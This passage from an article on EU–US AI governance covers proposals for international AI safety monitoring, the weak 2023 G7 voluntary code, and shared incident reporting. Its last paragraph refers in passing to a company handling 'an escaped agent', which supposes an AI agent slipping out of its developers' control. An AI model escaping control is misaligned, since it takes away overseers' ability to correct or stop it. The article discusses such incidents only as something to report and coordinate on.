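European leaders want to deal with the problem internationally. António Costa, the president of the European Council, told the UN General Assembly in September that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global standards, according to *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has also backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The November open letter to EU leaders asked them to support a similar body proposed by Canada.

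Washington has resisted, arguing that international regulation would harm innovation. The Financial Times reported in November that the EU was renewing its efforts, hoping the midterm elections had weakened Trump. According to Uuk's summary of the report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress but expected it to take time. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but it can't negotiate an international agreement in the president's place.

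A vague agreement would achieve little, as an earlier attempt shows. In 2023, the G7 countries, including the United States, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI* described the code as a possible first step towards common rules, but said it would need an enforcement mechanism to change companies' behaviour substantially. Three years later, the EU and the United States still use different tests, forms and thresholds.

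Incident reporting may be the best subject for a narrower agreement. Virkkunen points out that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders. The Trump administration rejects global rules but has shown that it will cooperate on incidents. Amodei notes that it took steps in September to set up a reporting hotline with China. The EU and the United States could agree on one form for serious incidents while each kept its own definitions and deadlines. Neither would have to trust the other's tests, and a company dealing with an escaped agent would have fewer reports to write.
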